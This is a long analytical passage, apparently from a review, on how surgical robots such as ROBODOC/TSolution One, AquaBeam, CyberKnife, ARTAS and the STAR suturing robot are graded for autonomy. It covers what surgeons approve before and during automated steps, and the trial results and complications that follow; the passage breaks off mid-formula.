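Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, put an early model, the ROBODOC, at level 0 for its first hip operations in 1992 and at level 2 for knee replacements with a computer planning system in 2000. They put the later TSolution One at level 3, as do Lee and colleagues. Singh (2022), in *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery*, uses a hip-replacement robot as the example of level 2, while Gumbs and colleagues grade bone milling at level 4. All of them use a scale from 0 to 5, and they broadly agree on what the machines do.

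Much of the disagreement comes from the role of the plan in the definitions. On the LASR scale, the surgeon supplies the details of the task at level 2, and the robot derives a plan from the patient's scans at level 3. The TSolution One's software designs a procedure for the individual patient, which points to level 3. But a level 3 robot, by the same definition, also monitors the surgical environment and updates its strategy as it works. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues likewise write that a level 3 robot understands its surroundings and alters the plan during the procedure. Yet they write that the TSolution One cannot distinguish between types of tissue and simply carries out its scheduled cuts. It therefore belongs at level 2 by that part of the definition.

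Attanasio and colleagues, among others, call a machine autonomous only if it can replan in response to a large change. By that standard, a robot that mills a fixed shape is only automatic, and a strict grader could say it has no autonomy. That is probably the best defence of the level 0 grade. But the grade fits Yang's wording badly, since the typical level 0 robot is teleoperated and nobody steers a milling robot by hand.

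Gumbs and colleagues arrive at level 4 because they consider only whether the machine alters the tissue, not who drew the plan or whether it can change. Haidegger's level 4 describes a robot that performs the complete procedure from a plan that a person has approved. A robot that only does the milling in a joint replacement doesn't meet that definition, because the surgeon still opens the joint and fits the implant.

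Some of the spread probably comes from loose grading. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues put the da Vinci at level 0 for its approval in 2000 and at level 2 for its use on tumours at the base of the tongue in 2005, although the surgeon steers the instruments in both cases.

Describing a robot by the IEC's four functions avoids most of this argument. For the TSolution One, planning software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it, and the surgeon monitors the cutting. This shows what the surgeon decides without requiring anyone to work out the robot's level.

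### What a level leaves out

For anyone interested in approval, the most serious objection to the levels is that approval appears at three of them. The surgeon starts a task at level 2, chooses or approves a strategy at level 3, and approves a complete plan at level 4. None of these definitions specifies how often the robot needs approval. A level 3 robot that sews a join with 20 stitches could need it once for the whole row or before each stitch. With Kilmer and colleagues' kidney robot, a person checks every new cutting path, but the robot would still fit the description "the robot proposes and a person approves" if the person checked only the first path.

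One could reasonably argue that the scales sort decisions by kind, not by frequency, since choosing between three plans is a different job from accepting the only one on offer. But the scales don't agree on the kinds either. Yang and colleagues' definition of level 3 explicitly includes a surgeon approving a single plan that the robot has already selected. On the LASR scale, the same approval is typical of level 4.

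Levels also don't measure risk. Mistakes by the ARTAS hair robot, which is at level 3, mostly result in lost hair, while a mistake with a teleoperated robot at level 1 can cut the common bile duct. Gumbs and colleagues argue that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators effectively work at level 5 already, because they sense, decide and act for years without a clinician, and doctors implant them routinely. Lee and colleagues accept the objection and write that risk ultimately depends on the procedure. Yang and colleagues expect the danger from malfunctions to grow as human oversight shrinks. That may well be true for two versions of the same robot doing the same task, but it doesn't help compare the risks of a hair transplant and a bowel repair.

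*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) adds two grades, each from 1 to 5, to the level of autonomy. The first describes the environment, from a training phantom to a living body with all its natural movements. The second describes the task, from moving pegs on a training board, through suturing at grade 4, to stopping acute bleeding at grade 5. The grades distinguish a robot that sews silicone from one that sews a breathing pig, which the level alone can't do. But both grades measure difficulty, not how badly a mistake would harm the patient. A technically easy step, such as clipping a duct, can cause serious harm if the robot clips the wrong one.

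A single robot can also work at several levels during one operation, but Lee and colleagues grade each robot by its highest capability. They rate the Senhance at level 2, apparently because of features such as its automated camera, although the surgeon still controls the instruments that cut. The division of work also varies within a level. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a 2026 paper on dental robots, divides level 2 into semi-active and active robots. The dentist positions a semi-active robot's arm in the patient's mouth before the robot starts its task, while an active robot moves to the site by itself and then prepares the bone for the implant.

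The natural remedy is to grade each function separately, as *The robotic PIANO* recommends. The paper also recommends stating, for each automated function, where it works, how uncertain it is, how it can fail, how it hands over control, who can override it and who is accountable. A surgeon could use such a list, though it is much less convenient than a number.

Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale from human control to computer control, because it implies that a person loses whatever control the machine gains. Shneiderman treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a lot of both. For example, a stitching robot could plan and sew every stitch while the surgeon can adjust any stitch before it is sewn. The argument works well for a whole task but less well for a single choice, because if the surgeon and the software disagree about which tube is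 the cystic duct, only one can have the final say.

### Uses that survive the objections

Some of this criticism judges the scales by a purpose they were not designed for. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* responds to the complaint that Sheridan and Verplank's levels give designers no guidance by noting that the original paper was never meant to provide any. The levels gave people a way to discuss the options between full manual control and full automation, and the surgical scales still do that. For example, if a "robot surgeon" in the news is at level 1 on the LASR scale, readers can tell that a person was steering it.

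The levels are also good enough for large comparisons, where a few disputed grades don't change the overall result. Vasey, Lippert and colleagues (2022), in *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, used Yang's levels to sort 129 studies of AI for use during robotic operations. They put 97 at level 1, 30 at level 2 and two at level 3. None of the studies involved patients, and only four used living animals. Regrading the two level 3 studies would not change the general finding that this research was mostly about assistance and was far from clinical use.

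The more autonomy a surgical robot has, the more attention its designers should pay to the person who supervises it. The IEC report lists what to examine: whether operators understand what is going on, how fast they can react, and whether they can detect a malfunction.

A robot's level of autonomy can also help to decide how accurate it has to be. Vasey and colleagues give the example of software that identifies the correct piece of tissue to remove 90 per cent of the time. They suggest this might be good enough at level 3, where a person validates every plan, but not at level 4, where a person supervises only occasionally. The reasoning depends on how well the person checks, which doesn't affect the robot's level. If the surgeon catches four out of five wrong targets, the share of operations with a wrong target falls from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but it stays at 10 per cent if the surgeon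 approves every plan.

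## What do clinicians approve in robots already used on patients?

For years, some machines have cut bone, removed prostate tissue or irradiated tumours without a hand guiding the tool. With most of them, the clinician approves one detailed plan and then watches the machine carry it out. Lee and colleagues write that robots at levels 2 and 3 limit risk in this way, by requiring the surgeon to review and decide on the automated actions. This works fairly well for what the plan covers, but some of the worst harm in the trials came from what the plan left out, such as the muscle around a hip joint.

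### Signing off a knee

*Active robotic technologies for total knee arthroplasty* (Stulberg and Zadzilka, 2021) describes knee replacement with TSolution One, the successor to the bone-milling robot ROBODOC. The manufacturer drafted a plan from a CT scan of the leg and the surgeon's usual preferences. The surgeon checked that the software had outlined the bones correctly, adjusted the size, depth and angle of each implant part, and chose the order of the cuts. The surgeon then gave the plan a single formal approval, covering all the milling of both bones, and saved it to a disc or USB drive for the robot.

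Another check in the operating room, called registration, matches the planning scan to the patient's leg. The team clamps the leg to the robot, and the surgeon touches about 36 points on the thigh bone and 35 on the shin bone with a probe. If the points fit the scan badly, the software rejects them and the surgeon has to repeat some or all of them. The arm then mills the thigh bone followed by the shin bone, checking before each that it can reach the whole area, but nobody approves the individual passes of the cutter.

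While the cutter runs, the surgeon can interrupt it but not steer it. Park and Lee, in *Comparison of Robotic-Assisted and Conventional Manual Implantation*, describe the same limit in active bone robots generally. TSolution One has a stop button that stays engaged once pressed, according to the FDA summary republished by Innolitics, a medical software firm. The robot also stops by itself if probes on the bones detect movement. It can resume afterwards because two markers on the bone let the team match the bone to the scan again.

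On the version of the robot that Liow, Chin and colleagues used in Singapore (*THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, 2017), the surgeon could not revise the plan during the operation. If the approved plan turned out not to suit the knee, the surgeon had to abandon the robot and continue by hand.

### Water, radiation, hair and light

The AquaBeam water jet treats benign prostate enlargement. The surgeon plans the cut in the operating room on a live ultrasound image. According to PROCEPT BioRobotics' *The only ultrasound-guided, robotic-assisted waterjet therapy for the treatment of BPH*, the plan can spare the bladder neck, the external sphincter and the verumontanum, a small ridge where the ejaculatory ducts open. The jet then removes a "predetermined volume of tissue", according to the FDA file at Innolitics, while the surgeon watches the cutting on ultrasound.

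CyberKnife moves a radiation source around the patient on a robotic arm. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues date its approval in the United States to 2001. Doctors and a medical physicist approve the dose plan in advance, including the dose to healthy organs. X-ray images during treatment show whether the target has shifted. The arm corrects for small shifts, and treatment pauses for large ones.

With the ARTAS hair robot, the physician approves something less specific, a rule for choosing follicles rather than a list of them. The physician chooses the area of scalp and settings such as the spacing and depth of the punches, and software picks the individual follicles. According to the maker's description, cited by Lee and colleagues, the software also tracks each follicle and adjusts when the patient moves. Leaving the choice of follicles to software is tolerable because a badly chosen one does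 little harm.

In laser eye surgery, clinicians approve the settings in advance, and the reshaping laser fires only while the surgeon holds down a foot pedal (hold-to-run control).

| Machine | What the clinician approves | What runs without further consent | How a person stops it | What makes it stop itself | Can it resume? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBODOC, TSolution One | Implant size and position, with all the cuts that follow from them | Milling of the bone | Stop button | Bone movement; before milling, a poor match or insufficient reach | Yes, once the team restores the match |
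| AquaBeam | A cutting contour on live ultrasound | Removal of the tissue inside the contour | The surgeon halts the jet | Equipment faults; the surgeon has to notice if the prostate shifts | Yes, if the contour still fits |
| CyberKnife | Target, beams and dose | Delivery of one session's beams | Staff pause it from outside the room | A shift too large for the arm to correct | Yes, with the remaining beams |
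| ARTAS | An area of scalp and the punch settings | Choice and punching of single follicles | Stop control | Loss of the camera's lock on the skin | Yes, at the next follicle |
| Laser eye surgery | The correction and the cutting pattern | The flap cut and the laser pulses | Releasing the pedal | Loss of suction, or an eye movement beyond the tracker's range | Usually for reshaping; a half-cut flap may mean postponing |

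### Why one approval can be enough

Approving the plan once is enough only if the plan still fits the patient when the machine makes its last cut. Bone keeps its shape, and a clamp holds it still. In laser eye surgery, a suction ring holds the eye in place while the laser cuts the flap. Scalps and tumours move, but cameras or X-rays can track them.

A surgeon can plan the cut for the prostate, even though it is soft and changes shape as the jet hollows it out, because the surgeon draws the contour just before cutting and the cutting is quick. *Treatment Algorithm for Management of Benign Prostatic Obstruction* reports an average cutting time of four minutes in the main trial. A plan for soft tissue can evidently stay usable for that long if somebody watches the cutting on ultrasound, but this doesn't show that a plan would stay usable through an hour of bowel surgery.

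The clinician also has to be able to inspect the plan, which is possible with all of these machines because they work inside a boundary that someone can define beforehand. Within that boundary, the machine rarely has to identify tissue. Liow and colleagues explain that TSolution One cannot tell bone from tendon, so the surgeon has to hold soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the robot. A gallbladder removal has no such boundary until the surgeon has exposed the cystic duct.

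### When the robot doesn't finish

Surgeons have had to abandon plans they had approved. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients to a hip replacement by hand or with ROBODOC. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18 per cent), the system failed and the surgeon finished by hand.

*Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022) describes a later series of 100 planned ROBODOC operations, mostly on knees. Surgeons abandoned the robot in 22 of them: two during planning, five after the anaesthetic, five after opening the joint and ten after milling had begun. So surgeons caught only about half of the problems in the checks before milling. Liow and colleagues aborted 10 per cent of their robotic knee operations.

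The American trial of TSolution One did better. Stulberg and Zadzilka report that the robot completed 107 of 115 knees. Three of the other eight had no robotic cutting, one because of an accidental shut-off and two because the arm failed its reach check. In the remaining five, the robot finished the thigh bone and the surgeon cut some or all of the shin bone by hand. The rate of abandoned operations may have fallen as the machines improved, though the trial also excluded severe deformities and knees with previous open surgery.

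Deformity can make it impossible to match the joint to the scan. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* describes ten abandoned robotic operations on patients whose joints had been damaged by repeated bleeding. Six were abandoned because the landmarks the surgeon was supposed to touch no longer existed, and four because the tendon below the kneecap got in the way of the cutter.

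These interruptions are easier to manage in bone surgery than they would be in most other surgery, because the joint is already open, the surgeon has ordinary instruments to hand, and a manual operation needs much the same cuts. Even so, Liow and colleagues describe a patient whose shin implant ended up too far to one side after the team abandoned the robot, and who needed another operation 20 months later. If a robot may stop partway through an operation, the surgeon must be able to take over from that point, which is harder than doing the whole operation by hand.

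### Damage outside the plan

In the trial by Honl and colleagues, ROBODOC carried out the approved part of the work very well. After robotic surgery, the implant's stem sat straighter in the bone and patients' legs differed in length by an average of 0.18 centimetres, compared with 0.96 centimetres after manual surgery. But the new hip dislocated in 11 of the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed further surgery for repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp, compared with none of the 78 comparable manual patients.

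In every one of those further operations, surgeons found a rupture in the tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the pelvis. Honl and colleagues believe that muscle damage caused the extra dislocations. The cutter may have damaged the muscle directly, or the surgeon may have had to pull it further aside to make room for the robot. The plan showed only a cavity in a bone and the position of an implant, so a surgeon would not have learned anything about the muscle by checking it, however carefully.

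The figure of 61 excludes the 13 converted operations, which could have distorted the comparison. But even if none of those 13 hips dislocated, the rate for everyone assigned to the robot would be 15 per cent, against 4 per cent for manual surgery. An earlier randomized trial in the United States, however, found no more complications with ROBODOC than with manual surgery, and all three fractures of the thigh bone during surgery happened in the manual group. The high dislocation rate therefore isn't an inevitable result of robotic bone milling, and may have depended on how the surgeons exposed the hip.

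Knee surgery has the same weakness. Nogalo and colleagues found that accidental injuries were more common with active robots, which cut by themselves, than with robots that leave the surgeon in control of the cutting tool. In one trial of 32 knees operated on by robot, the harms included a ruptured patellar tendon, a nerve injury and a dislocated kneecap. The numbers are small, and the studies used older machines.

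The robot's own safety stop can also fail unnoticed. *Unexpected fenestration of the lateral femoral cortex during robot-assisted THA* (Rhyu, Chun and colleagues, 2012) describes a 73-year-old woman whose hip replacement had passed every check before milling. Near the end, the surgeons stopped the cutter when they heard its sound change. The robot had milled a hole 1.5 centimetres wide and 8 centimetres long through the side of the thigh bone. The team repaired it with a longer implant stem, bone graft and wires.

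They later found that the sensor for bone movement had been less than 5 millimetres from the clamp holding the bone, where the bone could hardly move. Rhyu and colleagues reproduced the problem with a model femur. With the sensor 1 centimetre from the clamp, they could move the far end of the bone by 45 millimetres before the robot stopped. With the sensor 5 centimetres away, the robot stopped after about 16 millimetres of movement. The manufacturer's guide did not mention the issue. The surgeons had approved a sound plan and had good reason to trust the automatic stop, but someone listening to the cutter was the patient's best protection.

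The American TSolution One trial looks much safer. Its investigators watched for seven serious complications. The FDA summary gives an expected combined rate of 7.6 per cent, or about nine of the 115 patients, but no patient had any of the seven. The list did not cover everything that could go wrong, since Nogalo and colleagues mention a metal tack left in one patient's thigh bone. The trial had no manual control group, the manufacturer paid for it, and Stulberg is a paid consultant to the company.

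Its accuracy results show that a robot can follow a plan closely and still miss the surgeon's aim. Stulberg and Zadzilka report that every implant position controlled by the robot was within 1.5 millimetres or 1.5 degrees of the plan. Yet in the FDA summary, 11.2 per cent of the fully robotic knees had a leg alignment more than 3 degrees off the plan. Alignment depends on the ligaments as well as the bone, and the surgeon balanced the ligaments after the robot had been moved away, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

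### AquaBeam against surgery by hand

The main AquaBeam trial, called WATER, randomly assigned 181 men to the water jet or to TURP, the standard operation, in which the surgeon removes prostate tissue with an instrument passed through the urethra. *Complication Profile and Safety Outcomes of Aquablation in the Management of BPH* reports that 26 per cent of the AquaBeam group and 42 per cent of the TURP group had a complication that counted towards the trial's main safety result. Most of the difference came from milder but lasting problems, including sexual dysfunction and incontinence, which affected 7 per cent of men after AquaBeam and 25 per cent after TURP. The rate of more serious complications did not differ between the groups.

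Symptoms improved about equally in both groups, and the benefit lasted. At five years, 6 per cent of the AquaBeam group and 12.3 per cent of the TURP group had needed further treatment, according to *A Narrative Review of Robotic Aquablation in Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia Care*. The review's two-year figures, 4.3 and 1.5 per cent, favour TURP. The two comparisons may count different kinds of treatment, so neither should be given much weight.

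The sexual side effects are the best evidence for approving a contour once. Ten per cent of men lost the ability to ejaculate after AquaBeam, compared with 36 per cent after TURP. A surgeon can calmly mark the tissue around the ejaculatory ducts as off limits before any bleeding obscures the view, and the jet then stays within the approved contour. Experience with the robot also seems to matter less than one might expect. *WATER versus WATER II 5‐year update* notes that 14 of the 17 hospitals in WATER had never used the robot before.

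The contour doesn't cover bleeding. The jet cuts without heat, so it doesn't seal blood vessels, and the team has to control the bleeding afterwards. In *First Multi-Center All-Comers Study for the Aquablation Procedure*, which followed routine use outside a trial, 14 men (7.9 per cent) went back to the operating room because of bleeding and five needed a transfusion. One man had a perforated rectum and needed a temporary colostomy. *Aquablation therapy in large prostates (80–150 cc) for lower urinary tract symptoms* reports on WATER II, a maker-sponsored study of 101 men with larger prostates. The study also found lasting improvement, with repeat surgery in 3 per cent over three years, but the paper describes no comparison group.

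These trials compared robotic surgery with manual surgery, and none compared one approval with several, so they can't show whether an extra pause halfway through would have saved a tendon or prevented a bleed. They do show that results with a single approval can be as good as those of manual surgery, or better, when the plan includes the structures most at risk.

### Newer machines change who writes the plan

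The FDA cleared HYDROS, AquaBeam's successor, in August 2024 and again in October 2025. Surgical Robotics Technology's *FDA Approved Surgical Robots* (2025) describes its treatment planning as driven by AI. The surgeon still decides what the jet may remove, but increasingly does so by checking a proposal instead of drawing the contour from scratch. Surgeons using TSolution One already worked in a similar way, since the manufacturer drafted their plans. Checking a draft saves time, but the surgeon may never have looked closely at a part of the image that the draft got wrong.

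Newer knee robots also let the surgeon decide during the operation whether to keep or revise the original plan. *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* (2026) describes a system in which the surgeon confirms that the knee matches the scan before the team clamps it to the robot. The robot then mills to the original or revised plan and gives feedback on soft-tissue balance. The surgeons in Liow and colleagues' series could not revise the plan during the operation.

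## How did the STAR robot share decisions with its operator?

Bowel moves with every breath, and each new stitch pulls it a little out of shape, so a surgeon can't approve one plan for a whole row of stitches and then watch, as in knee surgery. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) is probably the best-documented attempt to deal with this problem. A team from Children's National hospital in Washington and Johns Hopkins University built it to sew the cut ends of a bowel together, and tested it on pigs in open surgery in 2016 and in keyhole surgery in 2022. By 2022 the operator mostly approved plans instead of single stitches, at least on artificial bowel. In live pigs, a person also had to approve every firing of the needle, a step that accounts of the robot often leave out.

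### The 2016 robot

eeDesignIt's *STAR* reports that autonomous robots rarely get even half the stitches right in ordinary sewing, where they have to push a curved needle through tissue and loop the thread. STAR's engineers avoided much of this work by giving the robot a suturing tool made for surgeons, the Endo360, which shoots a needle through the tissue at the flick of a switch. Simon Leonard, a computer scientist on the project, compares it to a nail gun. The robot aims this tool slowly, which lets a person check the aim before a shot that is too fast to correct halfway.

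In the 2016 experiments, the team held the bowel still outside the body and marked it with dots that glow under near-infrared light. One camera tracked the dots while another built a three-dimensional picture, and software planned a line of stitches. According to The Verge's *A robot surgeon has passed a major milestone*, a surgeon had to approve each stitch and reposition it by hand if necessary. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) add in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* that the operator had to monitor every sub-step and that the robot completed 57.8 per cent of the stitches without adjustment.

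News reports rounded this to 60 per cent but differed on what it measured. According to Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine*, the robot worked autonomously for 60 per cent of the experiment. Strickland, in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, writes that it did the whole job alone in 60 per cent of its trials. That would be a far greater achievement, because a robot that gets each stitch right 57.8 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will sew a row of 20 without help only about once in 58,000 attempts (0.578 to the power of 20).

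Peter Kim, the surgeon who led the project, insisted that the robot could have managed without help, and said the team had behaved "like parents with a young child that was about to walk". The 57.8 per cent figure doesn't show whether he was right, because an adjustment made out of caution counts the same as one that prevented a leak.

*Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016), the paper on these experiments, reports that STAR achieved better results than expert surgeons working by hand or with a teleoperated robot. Children's National's *Supervised autonomous robotic surgery is feasible and outperforms standard surgery techniques* highlights the even spacing of STAR's stitches and their resistance to leaks. Scientific American reports that STAR's joins withstood nearly twice as much pressure as hand-sewn ones before leaking, although the robot was slower.

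The live experiment used only four animals and one control. Rasa Zarnegar, a surgeon outside the team, told The Verge that joins of this kind normally fail in less than 1 per cent of operations. A robot that failed in 10 per cent of operations would still have about a two in three chance of completing four without a failure.

### Two plans and a 3-millimetre rule

In the keyhole version, one robot arm held the suturing tool and another held the cameras. A surgeon first cut the bowel and hung the two ends inside the abdomen from temporary threads, where they moved as the animal breathed. The team glued markers to the corners, and the software then planned each row of stitches from one marker to the next, so people determined where each row would start and finish.

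Blake Hannaford, a robotics researcher at the University of Washington, criticized the 2016 robot for relying on markers placed by people. The STAR group's later robots include a markerless system for closing the top of the vagina, which Kam, Wei and colleagues (2023) describe in *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure*, and one for joining blood vessels. *Autonomous Robotic System with Optical Coherence Tomography Guidance for Vascular Anastomosis* (2024) reports ex vivo tests of the blood vessel system.

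The operator started the planning step on the screen. The software waited for the pause at the end of a breath, because the three-dimensional camera projects a pattern of light onto the tissue and movement blurs the image. It then imaged the bowel and produced two plans. One had stitches 3 millimetres apart along the whole row, and the other added stitches at the corners, where a tight seal is harder to achieve.

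For each planned stitch, the software placed a model of the tool on the image and predicted whether it would collide with tissue. Saeidi and colleagues write in their account of the workflow that the system then discards unusable plans and generates new ones, but in their methods they write that it warns the operator, who can then request a new plan. In both versions, the operator chose one of the usable plans and approved it before the robot began to sew.

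The robot moved to the first position, fired the needle, waited for a human assistant to clear the loose thread, and pulled the stitch tight. It then took another image at the next pause in breathing. If any marker had moved more than 3 millimetres, the robot sent the operator a message suggesting a new plan, which the operator had to start and approve. Otherwise, it sent a message that the old plan was still usable, and it could go on to the next stitch.

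The 3-millimetre limit comes from the size of the tool. A larger shift is more than half the width of the jaw that closes around the tissue, so a robot following the old plan would put the needle in the wrong place. The planned distance between stitches was also 3 millimetres, which the team chose to prevent leaks, given the thickness of the bowel and the depth of each stitch. If the tissue slid that far along the row, the next stitch could land in the place planned for the one beside it.

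The software compared each new image with the one taken at the start of the plan, not with the previous one. Six shifts of 0.6 millimetres in the same direction would therefore trigger a new plan, although none would alone. But the rule depends only on the markers, and the edge between two corners could presumably bulge or fold without moving either marker very far.

The rule also can't show whether the last stitch worked. If the needle missed, or went through only one of the two layers of bowel, the operator had to notice, adjust the position slightly and repeat the stitch. The robot planned from a three-dimensional image, while the operator watched a flat one, which Saeidi and colleagues considered sufficient for supervision. A flat image may be enough to spot a stitch that missed completely, but it is less obvious that it is enough to check that both layers lie inside the jaw, which partly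 depends on depth. The team planned to add a sensor to the tool for this check.

### Artificial bowel

Saeidi and colleagues first compared STAR with surgeons on bowel phantoms. A platform moved each sample by 3 millimetres, 14 times a minute, to imitate breathing. The researchers also loosened and retightened the threads holding each sample three times to change its shape. STAR sewed five samples. Four surgeons each sewed one with manual keyhole instruments and one with a teleoperated da Vinci robot.

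STAR placed 118 stitches, 98 of them (83 per cent) correctly at the first attempt. For the other 20, the operator interrupted the robot, moved the tool by an average of 3.1 millimetres and restarted it. Twelve of these corrections were at corners, which were hard to reach with the tool. The surgeons had to reposition their needles more often, 0.44 times per stitch with the da Vinci and 1.03 times by hand, compared with 0.17 times for STAR.

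According to the paper, STAR completed more than 83 per cent of the suturing task autonomously, which is a little generous. The figure is the share of stitches that needed no correction, and it leaves out the operator's choice of plan and the assistant's work clearing the thread after every stitch.

The robot's stitches were also more consistent by one measure. Saeidi and colleagues divided the spread in spacing by the average spacing, which gave 26 per cent for STAR, 41 per cent for the da Vinci and 45 per cent for manual surgery. Adjusting for the average was reasonable because small gaps tend to vary less in absolute terms. But the surgeons sewed as they would in a patient, and with the da Vinci they placed their stitches only 1.6 millimetres apart on average. In millimetres, their spacing varied less than the robot's, with a standard deviation of 0.65 compared with 0.80. STAR therefore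 followed its 3-millimetre plan well, but its joins would not necessarily leak less than the surgeons' more closely stitched ones.

### More approvals in live pigs

For the live animals, the team gave the operator two more tasks to protect the animals and comply with the rules on their care. The operator had to fine-tune the robot's position before the first stitch and approve the firing of the needle. The team also gave the operator fewer plans to choose from, reduced the number of replanning steps, and lowered the robot's speed limits.

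| Decision | 2016, open surgery | 2022, phantoms | 2022, live pigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the stitches go | Software plans one line | Software offers two plans and the operator picks one | The same, with fewer options |
| Whether the plan still fits | The operator watches every sub-step | Software measures the markers and suggests a new plan, which the operator approves | The same, with fewer replanning steps |
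| Whether to fire the needle | A surgeon approves each stitch | The robot fires without further approval | The operator approves the firing |
| Whether the stitch worked | The operator | The operator | The operator |

The operator's role in firing the needle in the 2022 pig experiments was closer to that of 2016 than to that in the phantom tests. The robots' levels of autonomy don't reflect this. *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the 2022 paper, rated the new robot level 3 and the step-by-step robot of 2016 level 2. It based the higher rating on features such as the choice between plans, and the rating stayed the same when the operator also had to approve firing the needle.

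In the four pigs, STAR got 57 of 86 stitches (66 per cent) right on the first attempt. The operator's corrections were also larger than in the phantoms, averaging 3.9 millimetres with a maximum of 8.2. The paper lists several causes: swollen tissue that did not fit in the jaw, gas leaking from the abdomen, a tool that bent against the opening in the skin, and differences in the animals' size. The surgeon who operated on the control pig got 12 of 21 stitches (57 per cent) right on the first attempt, but one operation is not enough to show that the robot was better.

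Closer supervision may also have lowered the robot's score. An operator who has to approve a stitch will check the jaw's position more carefully and may correct a doubtful one that they would have accepted on a phantom. The published counts don't separate corrections that prevented a bad stitch from those that were unnecessary.

The 83 per cent figure therefore comes from tests on artificial bowel, in which the robot placed stitches without pausing for the operator's approval. Knowable Magazine's *Handing the surgeon's scalpel to a robot* gives the figure directly after describing the operation on a pig, so a reader could easily think it applies to living animals. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues write that STAR needs a person only to approve the plan. This is roughly true of the phantom tests, ignoring the corrections, but wrong for the 2022 pig operations.

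The comparison with 2016 has the same problem. Saeidi and colleagues compare the old 57.8 per cent with the new 83 per cent and attribute the improvement to the new features. If the result from live pigs is used instead of the 83 per cent, the increase is only about eight percentage points. But the new robot may have improved more than this suggests, because keyhole surgery is harder than open surgery.

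### Two weak joins

All the animals lived for a week before the researchers removed the joined bowel and tested how much pressure it could hold. They stopped at 1.2 pounds per square inch (psi) to preserve the tissue for examination under a microscope.

| Animal | Stitches | Corrections | Highest pressure held (psi) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 24 | 4 | 0.23 | 59.7 |
| STAR 2 | 17 | 7 | 0.12 | 55.6 |
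| STAR 3 | 24 | 11 | 1.2 (test limit) | 65.7 |
| STAR 4 | 21 | 7 | 1.2 (test limit) | 67.0 |
| Surgeon | 21 | 9 | 1.2 (test limit) | 25.6 |

Two of the robot's joins reached the test's pressure limit, as the surgeon's did. The other two held only a fifth and a tenth of that pressure. Saeidi and colleagues report an average of 0.69 psi and conclude that the robot could make leak-free joins as well as expert surgeons. That average doesn't show how widely the results varied, and the two results at the limit might have been higher if the test had continued. De Momi and Segato, in *Autonomous robotic surgery makes light work of anastomosis*, repeat the conclusion, though they list having only one manual operation among the study's limitations.

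With two weak joins out of four, the results don't support a claim that the robot performed as well as the surgeon. The weak joins should also concern anyone planning a trial in people, since Kim told Scientific American that a significant leak makes a patient three to ten times as likely to die. Still, the low pressures don't prove that the robot sewed badly. Both pigs with weak joins gained weight during the week, the healing tissue looked similar under the microscope in all five pigs, and another surgeon's join might have been just as weak.

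The number of corrections did not reliably indicate how strong the join would be. The first pig needed the fewest and had the second-weakest join, while the third needed the most and its join reached the test limit. Four animals are too few to establish a pattern, but one plausible reason is that an operator can see a misplaced needle more easily than a stitch that is too loose or has caught too little tissue. The operator approved or corrected what was visible on the screen, and the strength of the join could be measured only a week later.

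### The price of oversight

On the phantoms, STAR took an average of 55.4 minutes per join, compared with 51.1 for manual surgery and 32.0 for the da Vinci. Saeidi and colleagues attribute 19.7 of STAR's minutes to replanning and supervision, which the da Vinci did not need. With an average of 23.6 stitches per sample, replanning and supervision took 50 seconds per stitch.

In the pigs, planning took 8.5 minutes on average and supervision took 10.2. Together they made up 30 per cent of the robot's 62-minute average, or about 52 seconds per stitch. Without them, the robot would still have needed about 43 minutes, compared with 25.6 for the surgeon. Planning and supervision therefore account for about half of the difference, and slow, cautious movement probably accounts for much of the rest. The whole procedure, including opening and closing the abdomen, lasted about four hours.

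The 50 seconds include more than the time a person takes to approve a step. Planning time includes moving the camera towards the tissue, calculating the stitches and moving the camera back. Supervision time includes correcting the robot's aim. If the 10.2 minutes in the pigs were spent entirely on corrections, each correction took about 84 seconds, far longer than pressing a button. A robot that aimed better could therefore save most of the supervision time, while a faster approval screen would save little.

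Justin Opfermann, one of STAR's designers, told Knowable Magazine that newer, unpublished trials had success rates in the high 90s, and that a person might eventually only need to approve the plan. If 97 per cent of stitches succeeded, a join of about 21 stitches would need less than one correction on average.

The 3-millimetre rule also saved planning time. Each pig's operation needed an average of three plans, and each plan took almost three minutes. If the operator had requested and approved a new plan before every stitch, planning alone would have taken about an hour. With the rule, the team could limit approval to when the tissue had moved enough to matter. Much of the planning time was mechanical, and the researchers hoped to reduce it with a camera that could measure the bowel from further away.

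Hannaford raised a more basic objection to the time and equipment, which was that surgeons already join much bowel with staplers that take only seconds. The team answered that it had chosen the task to prove that a robot could cope with soft tissue. That seems fair for a research project, but a hospital would have to compare STAR with the stapler, and neither the 2016 nor the 2022 experiments made that comparison.

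### Approval before a half-second shot

At 14 breaths a minute, each breath lasts about 4.3 seconds. The bowel stays still for 1.14 seconds of that time, and the needle takes 0.5 seconds to pass through it, which leaves 0.64 seconds. An operator who waited for the bowel to stop moving would have to check the position of the jaw, decide and press the button in that time. A person can hardly judge that quickly whether two layers of bowel are lying correctly, so the operator has to give approval before the pause in which the needle fires.

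The software handled the exact timing. To arrive during a pause, the robot started moving at

start time = nT − d/v

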